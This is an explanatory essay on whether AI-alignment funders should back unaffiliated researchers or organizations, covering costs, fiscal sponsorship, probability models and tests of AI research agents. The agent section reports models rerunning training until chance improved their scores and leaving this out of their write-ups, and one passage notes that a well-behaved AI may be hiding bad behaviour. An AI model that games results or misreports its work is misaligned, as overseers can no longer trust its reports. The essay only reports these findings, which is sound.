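# Whether funders should back individual researchers rather than alignment organizations

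## What it means to fund an individual alignment researcher

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. People do this research at the companies that build the most advanced systems, at universities, and at alignment organizations, which are nonprofits and other companies that employ several people to do it. Since the late 2010s, some funders have also paid researchers outside these institutions who choose their own problems.

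A funder with one more million dollars to spend on alignment can pay several people to work alone or expand an existing organization. Supporters of funding individuals say that a field without agreed methods needs many separate attempts, that individuals cost less, and that organizations hire cautiously. Critics reply that people working alone get little feedback, repeat one another's efforts and are hard to vet. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, an essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describes independent research as "a band-aid to a much bigger problem". The essay adds that many experienced engineers at technology companies would join an alignment organization but would not risk working independently. If so, the choice between funding individuals and funding organizations also affects who enters the field.

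### Two meanings of "independent"

In 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, set up in 2025. OpenAI's announcement, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, uses "independent" for research outside the frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable models. According to UK AISI, the fund's grantees include the economics professors Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. A lead applicant needs an employment contract with a host organization. If an applicant has no such contract, the fund usually pairs them with a sponsoring organization, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

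Elsewhere, "independent" means outside any institution, and only that sense matters for the choice between individuals and organizations. A clearer term is "unaffiliated researcher", someone who does research on a grant, with no employer or university position. OpenAI argues for exploratory work that does not follow any one company's plans. That argument applies equally to a Yale professor, a ten-person nonprofit, and a person working alone, so it is weak evidence for funding unaffiliated researchers in particular.

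It isn't always clear who counts as an independent researcher. On the discussion page for the EA Forum's *Independent research* entry, the writer leaves open whether collaborative work counts and is inclined to include a bank clerk who does AI safety research in the evenings. These cases are mostly easy for a funder to settle, because someone else already pays the clerk, while two grantees who write a paper together still depend on their grants.

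### The main funders

Four funders come up throughout the debate. One is the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and used donors' money to make small grants through open applications. It became an early and large funder of unaffiliated alignment researchers. By the time it announced its closure in 2026, it had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, which housed it. The average grant was about $43,000, though many went to organizations or to subjects other than alignment.

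Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is much larger. It works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and reports giving more than $4 billion across all causes since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grant rounds funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, runs a public platform best known for regranting, in which it gives selected people budgets to grant at their own discretion. Thirteen of these regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*.

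The sums and grant counts below come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses from public information. Each average is a sum divided by its grant count.

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Grants | Average grant | A route for someone with no institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million (public grants only) | 226 | $1.8 million | Career development grants |
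| SFF | $35 million | 89 | $390,000 | Only through a fiscal sponsor |
| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $26,000 | Regrantors and other donors on the platform |
| LTFF | $3 million | No count given | Unknown for 2025 | Open application |

Manifund made slightly more grants than Coefficient Giving with less than a fiftieth of the money. The dispute over funding individuals therefore concerns a small share of AI safety spending but a much larger share of funders' decisions.

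### Three kinds of grant

A grant to an individual may pay for a career change, one bounded project, or long-term work on the person's own research agenda. Adam Gleave, then a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, drew roughly this distinction in the fund's public Q&A (2020). Most arguments for and against individual funding apply much better to one of these uses than to the others.

Career grants are the easiest individual grants to reconcile with a preference for funding organizations. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* covers graduate study, unpaid internships and periods of independent study. One of its example applicants is a recent physics PhD who wants six months to learn machine learning and try some projects in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Alexandra Souly, a past recipient, left a software job at Microsoft, used the grant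 to take a master's degree at University College London, and later joined UK AISI. Coefficient Giving chose her story for publication, so it illustrates the programme's purpose but not its success rate.

Gleave argues for grants to individuals on the grounds that organizations pass over candidates who might turn out very good or might not, because firing people damages morale and trial periods take up supervisors' time. A grant pays such a candidate to work independently and produce work to show employers. By this reasoning, the grant succeeds when the recipient joins an organization.

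A funder needs less confidence in a researcher to pay for a short, defined project. In October 2023 Joel Becker, a Manifund regrantor, paid Rob Long $7,200 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness, time that Long would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. (AI consciousness is a separate field close to alignment, but alignment researchers get the same kind of grant.) Becker only had to believe that five weeks of this work were worth the price, not that Long should work alone for years. Long founded an organization, Eleos AI, a year later.

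There is no sharp line between these grants and longer support. Joseph Bloom had already worked independently for six months when Manifund regrantors gave him $25,000 in July 2023 to continue for another six. He used the time to release SAE Lens, a software library for interpretability, among other projects, and now leads UK AISI's work on model transparency.

Funders disagree about lasting support for individual researchers. The LTFF first funded Joe Collman in November 2019 and renewed his grant in 2020, but Gleave said that renewals faced a higher bar than first grants because the fund knowingly made first grants that would probably fail. He thought it was hard to do great work independently and wanted a compelling case that no organization would suit the applicant. Other managers worried more about perverse incentives inside established institutions, especially academia, and were more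 willing to fund individuals. A participant in the session had the opposite concern to Gleave's, that recipients will drift back to safer work at universities and established organizations if one grant rarely leads to another.

The standard objections apply most strongly to this last kind of grant. Daniel Eth wrote in an LTFF payout report that the largest pitfall for long-term independent researchers is that their work becomes detached from the field's actual concerns. This is much more likely during five years on a private theory than during six months of supervised reading. The kind of grant also matters for cost comparisons, which make sense when a person would do similar research with or without an employer, but much less sense when the grant pays for training.

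### A field without an agreed problem

Funding a researcher's own agenda for years is easier to justify if nobody can say which agenda is right. People describe this condition when they call alignment preparadigmatic. The word comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who used "paradigm" for the framework shared by researchers in a mature science. In a preparadigmatic field, researchers do not yet agree on the central problems, the methods or the standards of success. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short explanation from Dovetail, a group that looks for the basic concepts needed to describe AI agents, applies the label to alignment as a whole but notes that researchers broadly agree on a cluster of phenomena that need explaining.

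People disagree about whether alignment is a problem that can be solved. Many researchers treat it as a machine-learning problem. They hope to find a training method that produces the intended behaviour, and to test that it keeps working as systems grow more capable. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake*, a post on the EA Forum, compares this hope to expecting a paper called "The Solution to Geopolitical Stability". It argues that alignment, like stability, is a condition that people maintain and renegotiate indefinitely. One commenter replied that an automated system good at managing and negotiating would itself be the solution, so the original goal is ambitious but coherent.

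Suppose a funder receives two proposals, one for a better training method and one for a theory of how people and AI systems might keep renegotiating what the systems should do. A reviewer who sees alignment as a machine-learning problem may find the theory vague, while one who sees it as an ongoing negotiation may find the training method useful but peripheral. The funder has no neutral panel to consult, because the reviewers disagree about what would count as progress.

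Some researchers dislike the label. They point out that alignment aims at a particular product, a powerful AI system that is safe, so people who disagree about methods may still recognize success. This matters to funders because the more a field agrees on what success is, the better they can rank proposals, and the weaker the case for spreading money across many unranked ones.

### Arrangements between working alone and taking a job

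Few unaffiliated researchers receive only money. Many also have a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers a grant for a person or project without charitable status, usually for a fee. The reasons are mostly legal. A participant in the LTFF's 2020 session explained that a charity can easily give money to another charity but may find it difficult to give money to a private person. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* lists grants to individuals among those that made the fund's work legally complex. SFF will not recommend money for an individual who lacks a sponsor. In *Lightcone Commons*, which describes a new funding platform, Habryka (2026) promises fiscal sponsorship for individuals whose work qualifies as charitable.

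Virtual research institutes such as the Ronin Institute and IGDORE do a little more than fiscal sponsors. They administer grants from academic funders, usually charging less than a university does for overhead (offices, administration and management). They can also formally employ a researcher, which may help with health cover. But neither a fiscal sponsor nor a virtual institute necessarily provides a supervisor or nearby colleagues, so the objections about isolation still apply almost in full.

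Other arrangements do give researchers people to work alongside. A mentored fellowship provides an experienced supervisor, and often a stipend, for a fixed term. Kairos, a nonprofit founded in 2024, runs one called SPAR, which it describes as the largest research training programme in the field. A shared office gives researchers desks and neighbours without employing them. Constellation, in Berkeley, hosts visitors and people from many organizations. Coefficient Giving's grant for Bryce Cai's move into AI safety covered his living expenses, and during that time he also spent a week at Constellation by invitation.

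These arrangements give a funder more ways to spend the million dollars. A funder can leave researchers unaffiliated and pay separately for mentoring and an office, but those costs then belong in any comparison with an organization. The arrangements also show that lacking an employer and lacking colleagues are separate problems, though critics tend to treat them as one. Gleave's doubts were partly about colleagues. He said he would be more enthusiastic about long-term independent research if the people doing it formed flourishing communities.

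### What kinds of evidence exist

Nobody has published a controlled comparison of the two ways of funding alignment research. A good one would randomly assign similarly promising applicants to individual grants or jobs at organizations, then have their work assessed some years later by judges who did not know which group each person was in. In practice, organizations choose their staff and funders choose their grantees, so the two groups may differ before either does any research. How much they differ is disputed. In the 2020 session, Asya Bergal, another LTFF manager, agreed with a participant who argued that entry-level jobs in AI safety were so competitive that a rejection was weak evidence of a person's ability.

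The existing evidence is more indirect. Cost calculations can show how many years of research a sum buys, but not what the research is worth. Theoretical arguments identify conditions under which many separate attempts should beat a few large ones, but don't establish whether alignment meets them. Researchers' own accounts are the best source on what working alone is like, though they come only from those who chose to write. Studies of biomedicine and other established sciences have far larger samples and sometimes a proper comparison group, but their findings may not apply to alignment. Funders explain their decisions in statements that they often write partly with donors in mind.

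Grant records come closest to measuring results. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked up what had become of the people and projects in the fund's early rounds. He used public information, did not contact the grantees, and had no comparison group of similar researchers at organizations.

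## What a researcher costs with and without an organization

In a simple calculation, a donation buys more research time from a researcher who works from home than from one at an organization. The researcher at home needs no office lease, operations staff or manager, but most of the saving comes from lower pay, and an organization could pay less too.

### A worked comparison

The figures in this comparison are illustrative. Suppose an unaffiliated researcher accepts $80,000 a year and spends $10,000 on compute, meaning rented processors and paid access to AI models. A fiscal sponsor adds a 10% fee. The total is $99,000 a year, so $1 million funds about ten person-years.

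Suppose also that an alignment organization pays a researcher $150,000, adds 25% for benefits and spends the same $10,000 on compute. Its office, operations and management cost another $52,500 per researcher. The total is $250,000, so $1 million buys four person-years.

The independent researcher's advantage of ten person-years to four comes mostly from lower pay and benefits, not from avoiding overhead. If they got the same pay and benefits as the employee, the advantage would shrink to about half a person-year.

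| Annual cost | Outside, lower pay | Outside, equal pay | Inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $80,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Benefits | $0 | $37,500 | $37,500 |
| Compute | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Sponsor's fee | $9,000 | $19,750 | $0 |
| Office, operations and management | $0 | $0 | $52,500 |
| Total | $99,000 | $217,250 | $250,000 |
| Person-years per $1 million | 10.1 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The low-paid outsider costs $151,000 less than the employee. Lower pay and benefits, including the fee charged on them, account for about $118,000 of that gap, or 78%. This share depends slightly on the order of the steps, and is 71% if the employee's pay is cut to $80,000 without benefits before the organization is removed.

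Even the remaining difference may be overstated, because the comparison uses average overhead. An organization that already has an office and a director may not need $52,500 more in overhead for each additional researcher a funder pays for. If a new hire adds only half that amount, the cost falls to about $224,000, close to the $217,000 for an outsider on equal pay. But growth can also raise overhead, for instance when a group becomes too large for one manager.

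### What funders have paid

Published grants to individuals range from well below $80,000 a year to well above $150,000. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) grant list *May 2021* (2021) includes $60,000 for Adam Shimi to spend a year on independent alignment research while moving from theoretical computer science. The LTFF payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists $220,000 for Alexander Turner's full-time stipend for a year and $100,000 for half of Vanessa Kosoy's stipend over two years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment organization, paid the other half of Kosoy's stipend, so the full stipend was about $100,000 a year.

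In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund also published fictional examples that its managers blended from real applications. Three were one-year research stipends of $55,000, $85,000 and $120,000. The table below counts each stipend as pay and adds the same $10,000 for compute and 10% fee as before. A funder that can pay the researcher directly avoids the fee.

| Researcher or example | Pay for a year | Cost with compute and fee | Person-years per $1 million |
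|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF example, computer science theorist in a cheap area | $55,000 | $71,500 | 14.0 |
| Adam Shimi | $60,000 | $77,000 | 13.0 |
| LTFF example, computer scientist changing fields | $85,000 | $104,500 | 9.6 |
| Vanessa Kosoy | $100,000 | $121,000 | 8.3 |
| LTFF example, machine-learning PhD working on interpretability | $120,000 | $143,000 | 7.0 |
| Alexander Turner | $220,000 | $253,000 | 4.0 |

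At Turner's rate, an unaffiliated researcher costs slightly more than the employee in the example. Experience and location each explain some of the range in costs, so comparing a recent graduate on a grant with a senior employee reveals little about how organizations affect cost.

Small grants can also give a false impression of what a researcher costs. Turner had received three earlier LTFF grants of about $30,000 each. One supplemented a year-long fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, so the grant was only part of his pay.

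Oliver Habryka, the LTFF manager who evaluated Turner's 2023 grant, said he set stipends by taking what the person could earn in industry and subtracting 30%. He thought much lower pay would send many of the best people to industry, but generous pay could attract people who expected less supervision than in a job and few demands for visible progress. He also thought self-employed people should get roughly 20–40% more than employees, because they cover their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. By that rule, a self-employed researcher needs $180,000 to $210,000 to match a $150,000 salary. The $187,500 of pay and benefits in the worked comparison falls within this range.

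Habryka was unsure how long the fund could keep paying at this level. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had financed many projects in the field, had collapsed a few months earlier. He thought it plausible that the fund should cut stipends substantially and accept losing some talented people.

### Sponsors' fees and organizations' overhead

The 10% fee is at the upper end of what sponsors of AI safety projects charge. Ashgro's *FAQs* give a typical range of 5–10% of a project's revenue and name an independent technical researcher with a grant as a strong candidate for sponsorship. Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* puts the fee at about 7% of spending. Tides, a multi-cause US sponsor, charges 9%, or 15% on government money. These differences barely affect the comparison, since cutting the fee from 10% to 5% raises the low-pay outsider's figure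 only from 10.1 to 10.6 person-years per million.

A sponsor's spending minimum can matter more than its percentage fee. Convergence Analysis asks for at least $100,000 in annual spending, which excludes a researcher who needs $80,000 for pay and $10,000 for compute.

A fee may also understate what the sponsor spends. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Fiscal Sponsorship Agreement*, written for software projects, sets the usual fee at 10% and says this generally doesn't cover all the work, so someone else pays part of the project's overhead. That gap is probably small at Ashgro, whose operations team relies mainly on fees.

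Tides estimates that a well-run independent nonprofit spends 20–30% of its revenue on administration and overhead. The illustrative organization spends 21%. If it spent 30%, each researcher would cost about $282,000, and $1 million would buy 3.5 person-years. An outsider on equal pay would then save the funder 23%, compared with 13% in the original example. Tides has a reason to estimate high, because it sells sponsorship as the cheaper alternative, and its figure covers nonprofits of every kind, so the organization's costs in this comparison remain assumptions.

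Some overhead makes researchers more productive. When a participant in the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 Q&A asked the managers how they would allocate $1 billion, Habryka guessed that he would give at least $10 million to each of the 20 people doing the best work, enough to "reliably build an exoskeleton around them". This would back individuals by giving them more support, and it would cost far more than any stipend. Another manager guessed that organizations with no obvious shortage of money could have 10–20% more impact if they invested twice as much in their staff, for example by paying for personal assistants and homes near the office. If so, more support helps, but its returns diminish quickly.

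### Whether an employer's benefits repay the fee

Participants in the same Q&A disagreed about whether an unaffiliated researcher benefits financially from an institution. Gavin Taylor, a board member of the virtual institute IGDORE, counted formal employment as an advantage. Linda Linsefors asked what stopped a funder from simply giving people money.

Steven Byrnes compared the costs of self-employment and joining an institution for his own project in the United States. He found that joining would leave him worse off even before the institution took a fee. A self-employed person pays self-employment tax, but payroll taxes on an employee are about as large when the employer's share is included. An employee also loses a US tax deduction for business income, and a self-employed person can buy health insurance directly.

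He warned that he might have made mistakes and that the answer could change with income or country. His calculation assumed that the goal was to request the smallest grant that would give him the same take-home pay. He said that someone who mainly wanted to avoid paperwork should join an institution and apply for a bit more money.

Byrnes's result is compatible with Habryka's 20–40% premium. Habryka compared a stipend with an employee's salary, which excludes what the employer spends on taxes and insurance. Byrnes counted those costs for both the independent researcher and the employee.

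Tax rules outside the United States may favour grants. An LTFF grantee living in Brazil asked a tax lawyer about the fund's agreement. The lawyer read the money as support for research rather than payment for services, which suggests the grantee would owe no income tax on it. An $80,000 grant on those terms is worth more to the researcher than an $80,000 salary.

### A basic income for researchers

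The most radical way to lower the price is to pay researchers only enough to live on. In an online discussion of support for independent researchers, one participant proposed a basic income for trusted people who want complete freedom over their work. The participant thought people could do good research on $30,000 a year, but later called that number an arbitrary example. With $10,000 for compute and a 10% fee, each researcher would cost $44,000 a year, and $1 million would buy almost 23 person-years. According to another comment, people can do good research on even less at CEEALAR, a residence also known as the EA Hotel.

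Under the proposal, low pay is a test of motivation as well as a saving. The participant argued that good work on a vague problem requires someone who cares about the problem, and that a person who won't do it for $30,000 may not care enough. Another participant replied that such pay forces researchers to keep resisting jobs that offer five to ten times as much. They preferred to select people by other means, such as references, and then pay at least a middle-class wage.

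The participants then disagreed about whether funders can select researchers well at all. The first argued that funders cannot recognize people much more competent than themselves, so careful selection excludes the best candidates. If a few researchers produce most of the valuable work, excluding them means losing much of it.

That is a reason to distrust references, but low pay also selects for people with savings, cheap housing or no dependants, none of which shows that someone can do alignment research. The argument also leaves out experienced engineers with good alternatives, the people Habryka feared losing to industry. A basic income might suit a young theorist who needs little more than time, but it is a poor way to attract experienced machine-learning researchers.

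### Costs that someone else pays

A grant's size doesn't reflect the work of choosing the recipient. The LTFF's managers were volunteers in 2020, and by 2023 the fund was raising money for its operating costs separately so that all other donations went to grantees. Its average grant in the year to March 2023 was $34,600. Giving away $1 million at that size takes about 29 grants, each with its own application to read and recipient to check. A funder can give an organization the same sum in one grant and let its managers choose and supervise the researchers. Part of the organization's $52,500 in overhead pays for that work.

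Evaluating an organization also takes considerable work. Habryka said in 2020 that the LTFF could not evaluate a new organization well enough to justify giving it $1 million, or even $500,000, a year. Its quick process worked for small projects and for established organizations that others were already evaluating.

*Lightcone Commons*, which Habryka launched in 2026, charges funders 5% on top of their grants for some of this work, including 2% for the evaluators who recommend the grants. The *Lightcone Commons* announcement suggests that funders who don't already trust an evaluator set aside about 10 hours a round, or 50 if they want to choose projects themselves. The platform makes the cost of checking visible, but it doesn't favour individuals or organizations because the charges are the same for both.

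The cost of mentoring often goes uncounted too. One of the LTFF's fictional grants is $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to spend nine months on a research collaboration with a senior researcher. The grant pays for the graduate's time, while the senior researcher presumably mentors on an employer's time or unpaid. If a mentor costs an organization $250,000 a year and spends a tenth of the week on an outsider, that mentoring costs the organization $25,000 a year. Including it would add about a quarter to the $99,000 cost of the low-paid researcher.

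Technology companies also cover some compute costs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training and adapting models. The credits, announced in August, are for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Suggested topics include safeguards that survive further training and ways to estimate the harm a released model could do.

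The maximum award is five times the compute budget in the worked comparison, so it could make an expensive project possible for someone working alone. But researchers can't spend credits on living expenses, and credits are worth little to a theorist. They also steer researchers towards work that uses the company's product, so a funder that relies on them to save money lets the company influence which experiments researchers can afford.

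### AI agents as a substitute for staff

A researcher inside an organization may have engineers to build experiments and colleagues to question the results. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could supply some of that help for the price of compute. In 2026, two groups tested how much of a research project agents could do by themselves.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables is given data unlike the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in credits for calling the model, more credits for processors, and full web access. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if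 reviewing for a leading conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' main weakness was judgement. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims without changing the design. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. A repeat of one question using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures.

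Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approaches. But grader bias would not explain why the agents also kept rejecting the drafts in their own reviews.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. The group asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a method for improving a model after its initial training, a task with a numerical result. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their work with a recent human invention, unknown to either model, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

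GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers adjusted for how much its method slowed training. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups included little or nothing about this. Kirgis and colleagues found no comparable misrepresentation in their experiments. The training data of two newer models probably included the human method, but they also failed to match it fully.

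Neither group tested a person working with agents, so any conclusion about unaffiliated researchers is an inference. The results suggest that agents can replace much of an engineer's help but less of what an experienced collaborator contributes. Someone who already chooses questions well could do more alone with agents. A beginner might only produce weak papers faster, and would also have to notice when an agent's reported improvement was luck. Researchers at organizations can use the same agents, so the agents don't automatically favour working alone.

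The help also costs money. Kirgis and colleagues' agents used roughly $1,000 to $1,200 in model credits per paper. At that rate, the $10,000 in the worked comparison would pay for eight to ten attempts if none of it went to processors.

These findings may not last. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. That month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested on tasks from Epoch AI's own work met the group's standard for its employees. At the end of 2026, a funder still had reason to budget for an experienced person's time alongside a solo researcher's compute.

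## The argument that an unsettled field should support many separate researchers

$1 million pays for about ten person-years of work by low-paid researchers outside organizations or four by well-paid employees inside them, on the illustrative figures. The extra years matter only if people use them for something worthwhile. Supporters of individual grants expect that they will, because alignment is preparadigmatic. They argue that nobody knows which approach will work and that organizations concentrate their staff on a few research agendas, so funding people outside organizations pays for attempts that nobody would otherwise make.

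John Wentworth makes this case from the researcher's side in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). He had received a few LTFF grants, expected to earn about $90,000 that year and set his own agenda. He argues that researchers lack both the answer to the problem and the right way to frame it, so finding a framing is a central part of the job. Someone not committed to an existing organization's strategy can start from a different view of the key problems.

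This freedom takes time away from research such as proofs and experiments. Wentworth quotes Kuhn on optics before Newton, when each writer had to build the field from its foundations and wrote as much to answer rival schools as to explain nature. He expects independent alignment researchers to spend a lot of effort explaining their assumptions, tools and strategy, both to get paid and to get useful comments. Colleagues who already share a framing can skip much of this explanation.

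In *How to turn money into AI safety?*, Charlie Steiner (2021) also favours many different bets but wants most research to happen in organizations. He compares grants to a stock portfolio, where risky investments are fine as long as their risks are uncorrelated. In his view, organizations let people get ideas from peers, combine skills and share equipment. He would expand existing groups and encourage experienced members to leave and found new ones.

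Steiner also doubts that organizations must concentrate on a few agendas. He points out that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, had many people working on many different things. If he is right, a funder can support varied research by helping organizations grow.

Wentworth replied in the comments that organizations can absorb few new people because they don't understand the problem well enough to divide it into parallel tasks. Steiner thought people could form an organization with less understanding than that if they were useful to talk to. He had enough untested questions about language models to occupy perhaps one intern. Wentworth's objection is strongest for organizations that assign staff parts of a single plan.

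### A probability model

Suppose *n* people each have a probability *p* of success, and one person's result reveals nothing about another's chances. The probability that everyone fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which rises with *n*.

If ten people each have a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 26%. For four people with an 8% chance each, it is 28%. The four would match the ten at about 7.3% each (0.927^4 ≈ 0.97^10). An organization that buys four person-years instead of ten therefore has to make each researcher about 2.4 times as likely to succeed to match the ten.

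Equal pay changes this result considerably. In the earlier cost comparison, $1 million bought 4.6 person-years from outsiders who got an employee's pay and benefits, against 4.0 inside an organization. If each outsider has a 3% chance, the organization breaks even when each of its researchers has about a 3.4% chance, and a little help from colleagues could make up that difference.

Nobody knows the real probabilities, and studies of team size in other sciences offer only indirect evidence on how much an organization adds. The formula also treats a failed attempt as worthless. One commenter on Steiner's post argued that researchers also learn from early exploration which directions look promising. That benefit depends on people publishing their failures and others reading them.

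The same commenter cautioned that trying many approaches works best for someone who can already guess which are promising, while a novice programmer may learn more by choosing one almost at random and pursuing it in depth. This gives funders a stronger reason to support many experienced people with different ideas than to ask many beginners to invent research agendas.

### Attempts that fail together

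The formula gives the wrong answer if the attempts depend on the same assumption. Suppose ten people all rely on one theory of how advanced AI will work, and the theory has a 10% chance of being true. Each person has a 30% chance of success if the theory is true and none if it is false. Each still has a 3% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls from 26% to 9.7%. Adding more people cannot raise it above 10%.

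The table compares this case with one in which four people share a theory, and each has an 80% chance of success if the theory is true and an 8% chance overall.

| Group | Everyone's chances are independent | Everyone relies on one theory |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people, 3% each | 26% | 9.7% |
| Four people, 8% each | 28% | 10.0% |

Funding the ten outsiders is clearly the better use of the money if their ideas are independent and the organization's four staff share a theory. If both groups have equally varied ideas, the four do slightly better. Supporters of individual grants therefore need to show both that outsiders are cheap and that their ideas differ from one another.

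Wentworth doesn't think this variety comes automatically. He quotes Adam Shimi's observation that most people who try an unexplored direction "end up going in the most obvious direction which everyone else has tried." He recommends using knowledge that few others in the field have, and he himself drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. He warns that an idea based on programming, some machine learning and the blogs that everyone in the field reads may well be old.

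A funder who follows this advice should care more about a researcher's background than about whether they have an employer. Ten recent graduates of the same training programme may be more alike than the staff of two rival organizations. One commenter on Steiner's post suggested listing the academic literatures that might help and assigning each to a researcher. That could reduce overlap, but the funder would give up some of the freedom of choice that makes individual grants attractive.

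### Success that nobody can recognize

More attempts also help less if researchers can't tell which ones worked. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on the EA Forum, gives four reasons to expect this difficulty. One is that an AI system that behaves well in tests may only have learned to hide its bad behaviour.

Suppose reviewers recognize every real success but mistake one failure in ten for a success. Ten people who each have a 3% chance of success produce an average of 0.3 real successes and 0.97 false ones, so about 24% of the apparent successes are real. Four people who each have an 8% chance produce 0.32 real successes and 0.37 false ones, so about 47% are real. The two groups have almost the same chance of solving the problem, but anyone who builds on the larger group's results will follow more false leads.

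Commenters on Steiner's post disagreed about how much this matters. One wanted funders to do only minimal checks, expecting people to notice great work and forget the rest. Another replied that the field has no reliable way to tell which work is great. Readers' votes and praise from well-known researchers are poor measures of quality, partly because people who want grants have reason to seek both.

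Wentworth supported funding many small approaches and thought in 2021 that there was probably room for more. But he expected the strategy to fail at a much larger scale because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. If funders don't know what good research looks like, more money encourages people to produce whatever impresses funders.

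Another commenter thought scarce money would make this worse, because applicants learn from each rejection to copy what funders seem to like. A basic income for everyone would remove the pressure. But a larger fund that still chooses among applicants may attract more of them, so Wentworth's concern remains for any realistic budget.

Weak research can do damage even if funders can afford to support it. Newcomers may learn from it, good researchers may struggle to find one another, and outsiders who consult an expert may get bad advice. Clinical trials eventually expose many medical treatments that don't work, but nobody can run an equivalent trial of a method meant for AI systems that don't exist yet.

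Alignment researchers also bypass some of the usual checks. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes young researchers who train, find funding and publish their own work within the field. Some expect human-level AI so soon that they are reluctant to spend time writing papers. Publishing this way is quick, but it leaves funders with fewer outside judgements to rely on.

One commenter on Steiner's post proposed a tournament as a substitute. One participant would make a proposal, another would try to break it, and a third would judge. The strongest participants would advance until only the best proposals and the hardest objections remained. The tournament could expose errors that a critic can explain, but it couldn't show that a surviving proposal would work on a future AI system.

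### Candidates whom employers pass over

Another argument for individual grants is that they let people whom cautious employers pass over build a track record, as Gleave pointed out in the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 Q&A. This argument holds even if their research is ordinary and produces no new agendas.

This search can be inexpensive. At the low-pay rate used earlier, six months of an outsider's work costs about $50,000. If one candidate in five proves excellent, the funder spends about $250,000 to find each excellent researcher, roughly what an organization spends on one researcher in a year. This assumes that a person's work alone shows how well they would do on a team. The search may also miss people who need a supervisor to do well.

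Gleave saw the same competition in university admissions, where he said extremely talented applicants for AI PhDs were missing out on offers they would have received a few years earlier. But he still preferred speeding up organizations' growth to having a large share of the field work alone for long periods.

Steiner suggests building the record inside an organization instead. He proposes programmes that combine an internship with graduate school, where trainees spend two to five years on work they are primarily responsible for. He wants the programmes to admit people without conventional academic credentials, whom a cautious admissions process might exclude.

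Such programmes take up supervisors' research time, so Steiner says funders would have to pay for them specifically. They could give better evidence of ability than a solo grant, because supervisors would see how trainees work as well as what they produce. But they can expand only as fast as organizations find supervisors, while a funder can pay an individual immediately.

### Ambition and career incentives

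An organization can also hire excellent people and then give them reasons to choose safe topics. In May 2026 Dan Braun, an interpretability researcher, wrote that he wished the median AI safety researcher chose much more ambitious problems, and that jobs and funding pushed people away from them. He wanted to celebrate people who had taken risks on ambitious projects, even ones that failed.

Braun's examples of valuable ambitious work include deep learning theory, some interpretability, agent foundations (the study of what agents are and how they reason), and Steven Byrnes's research on brain-like AI. Braun guessed that Byrnes could earn at least ten times as much by joining a frontier AI developer and doing less ambitious safety research.

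Those who replied included Buck Shlegeris of the alignment organization Redwood Research and a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. The discussion was mostly about funding. One commenter agreed that jobs discourage ambition, because many are at AI companies that steer staff towards currently important problems. But the commenter did not think funders had the same bias, and thought readers of LessWrong, a discussion site popular with alignment researchers, were already too credulous about ambitious new directions.

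The commenter was glad that the Alignment Research Center had pursued its ambitious agenda, but thought interpretability had probably harmed the field by drawing people away from better work. If so, when a funded agenda fails, the field loses both the grant money and the other work its researchers could have done.

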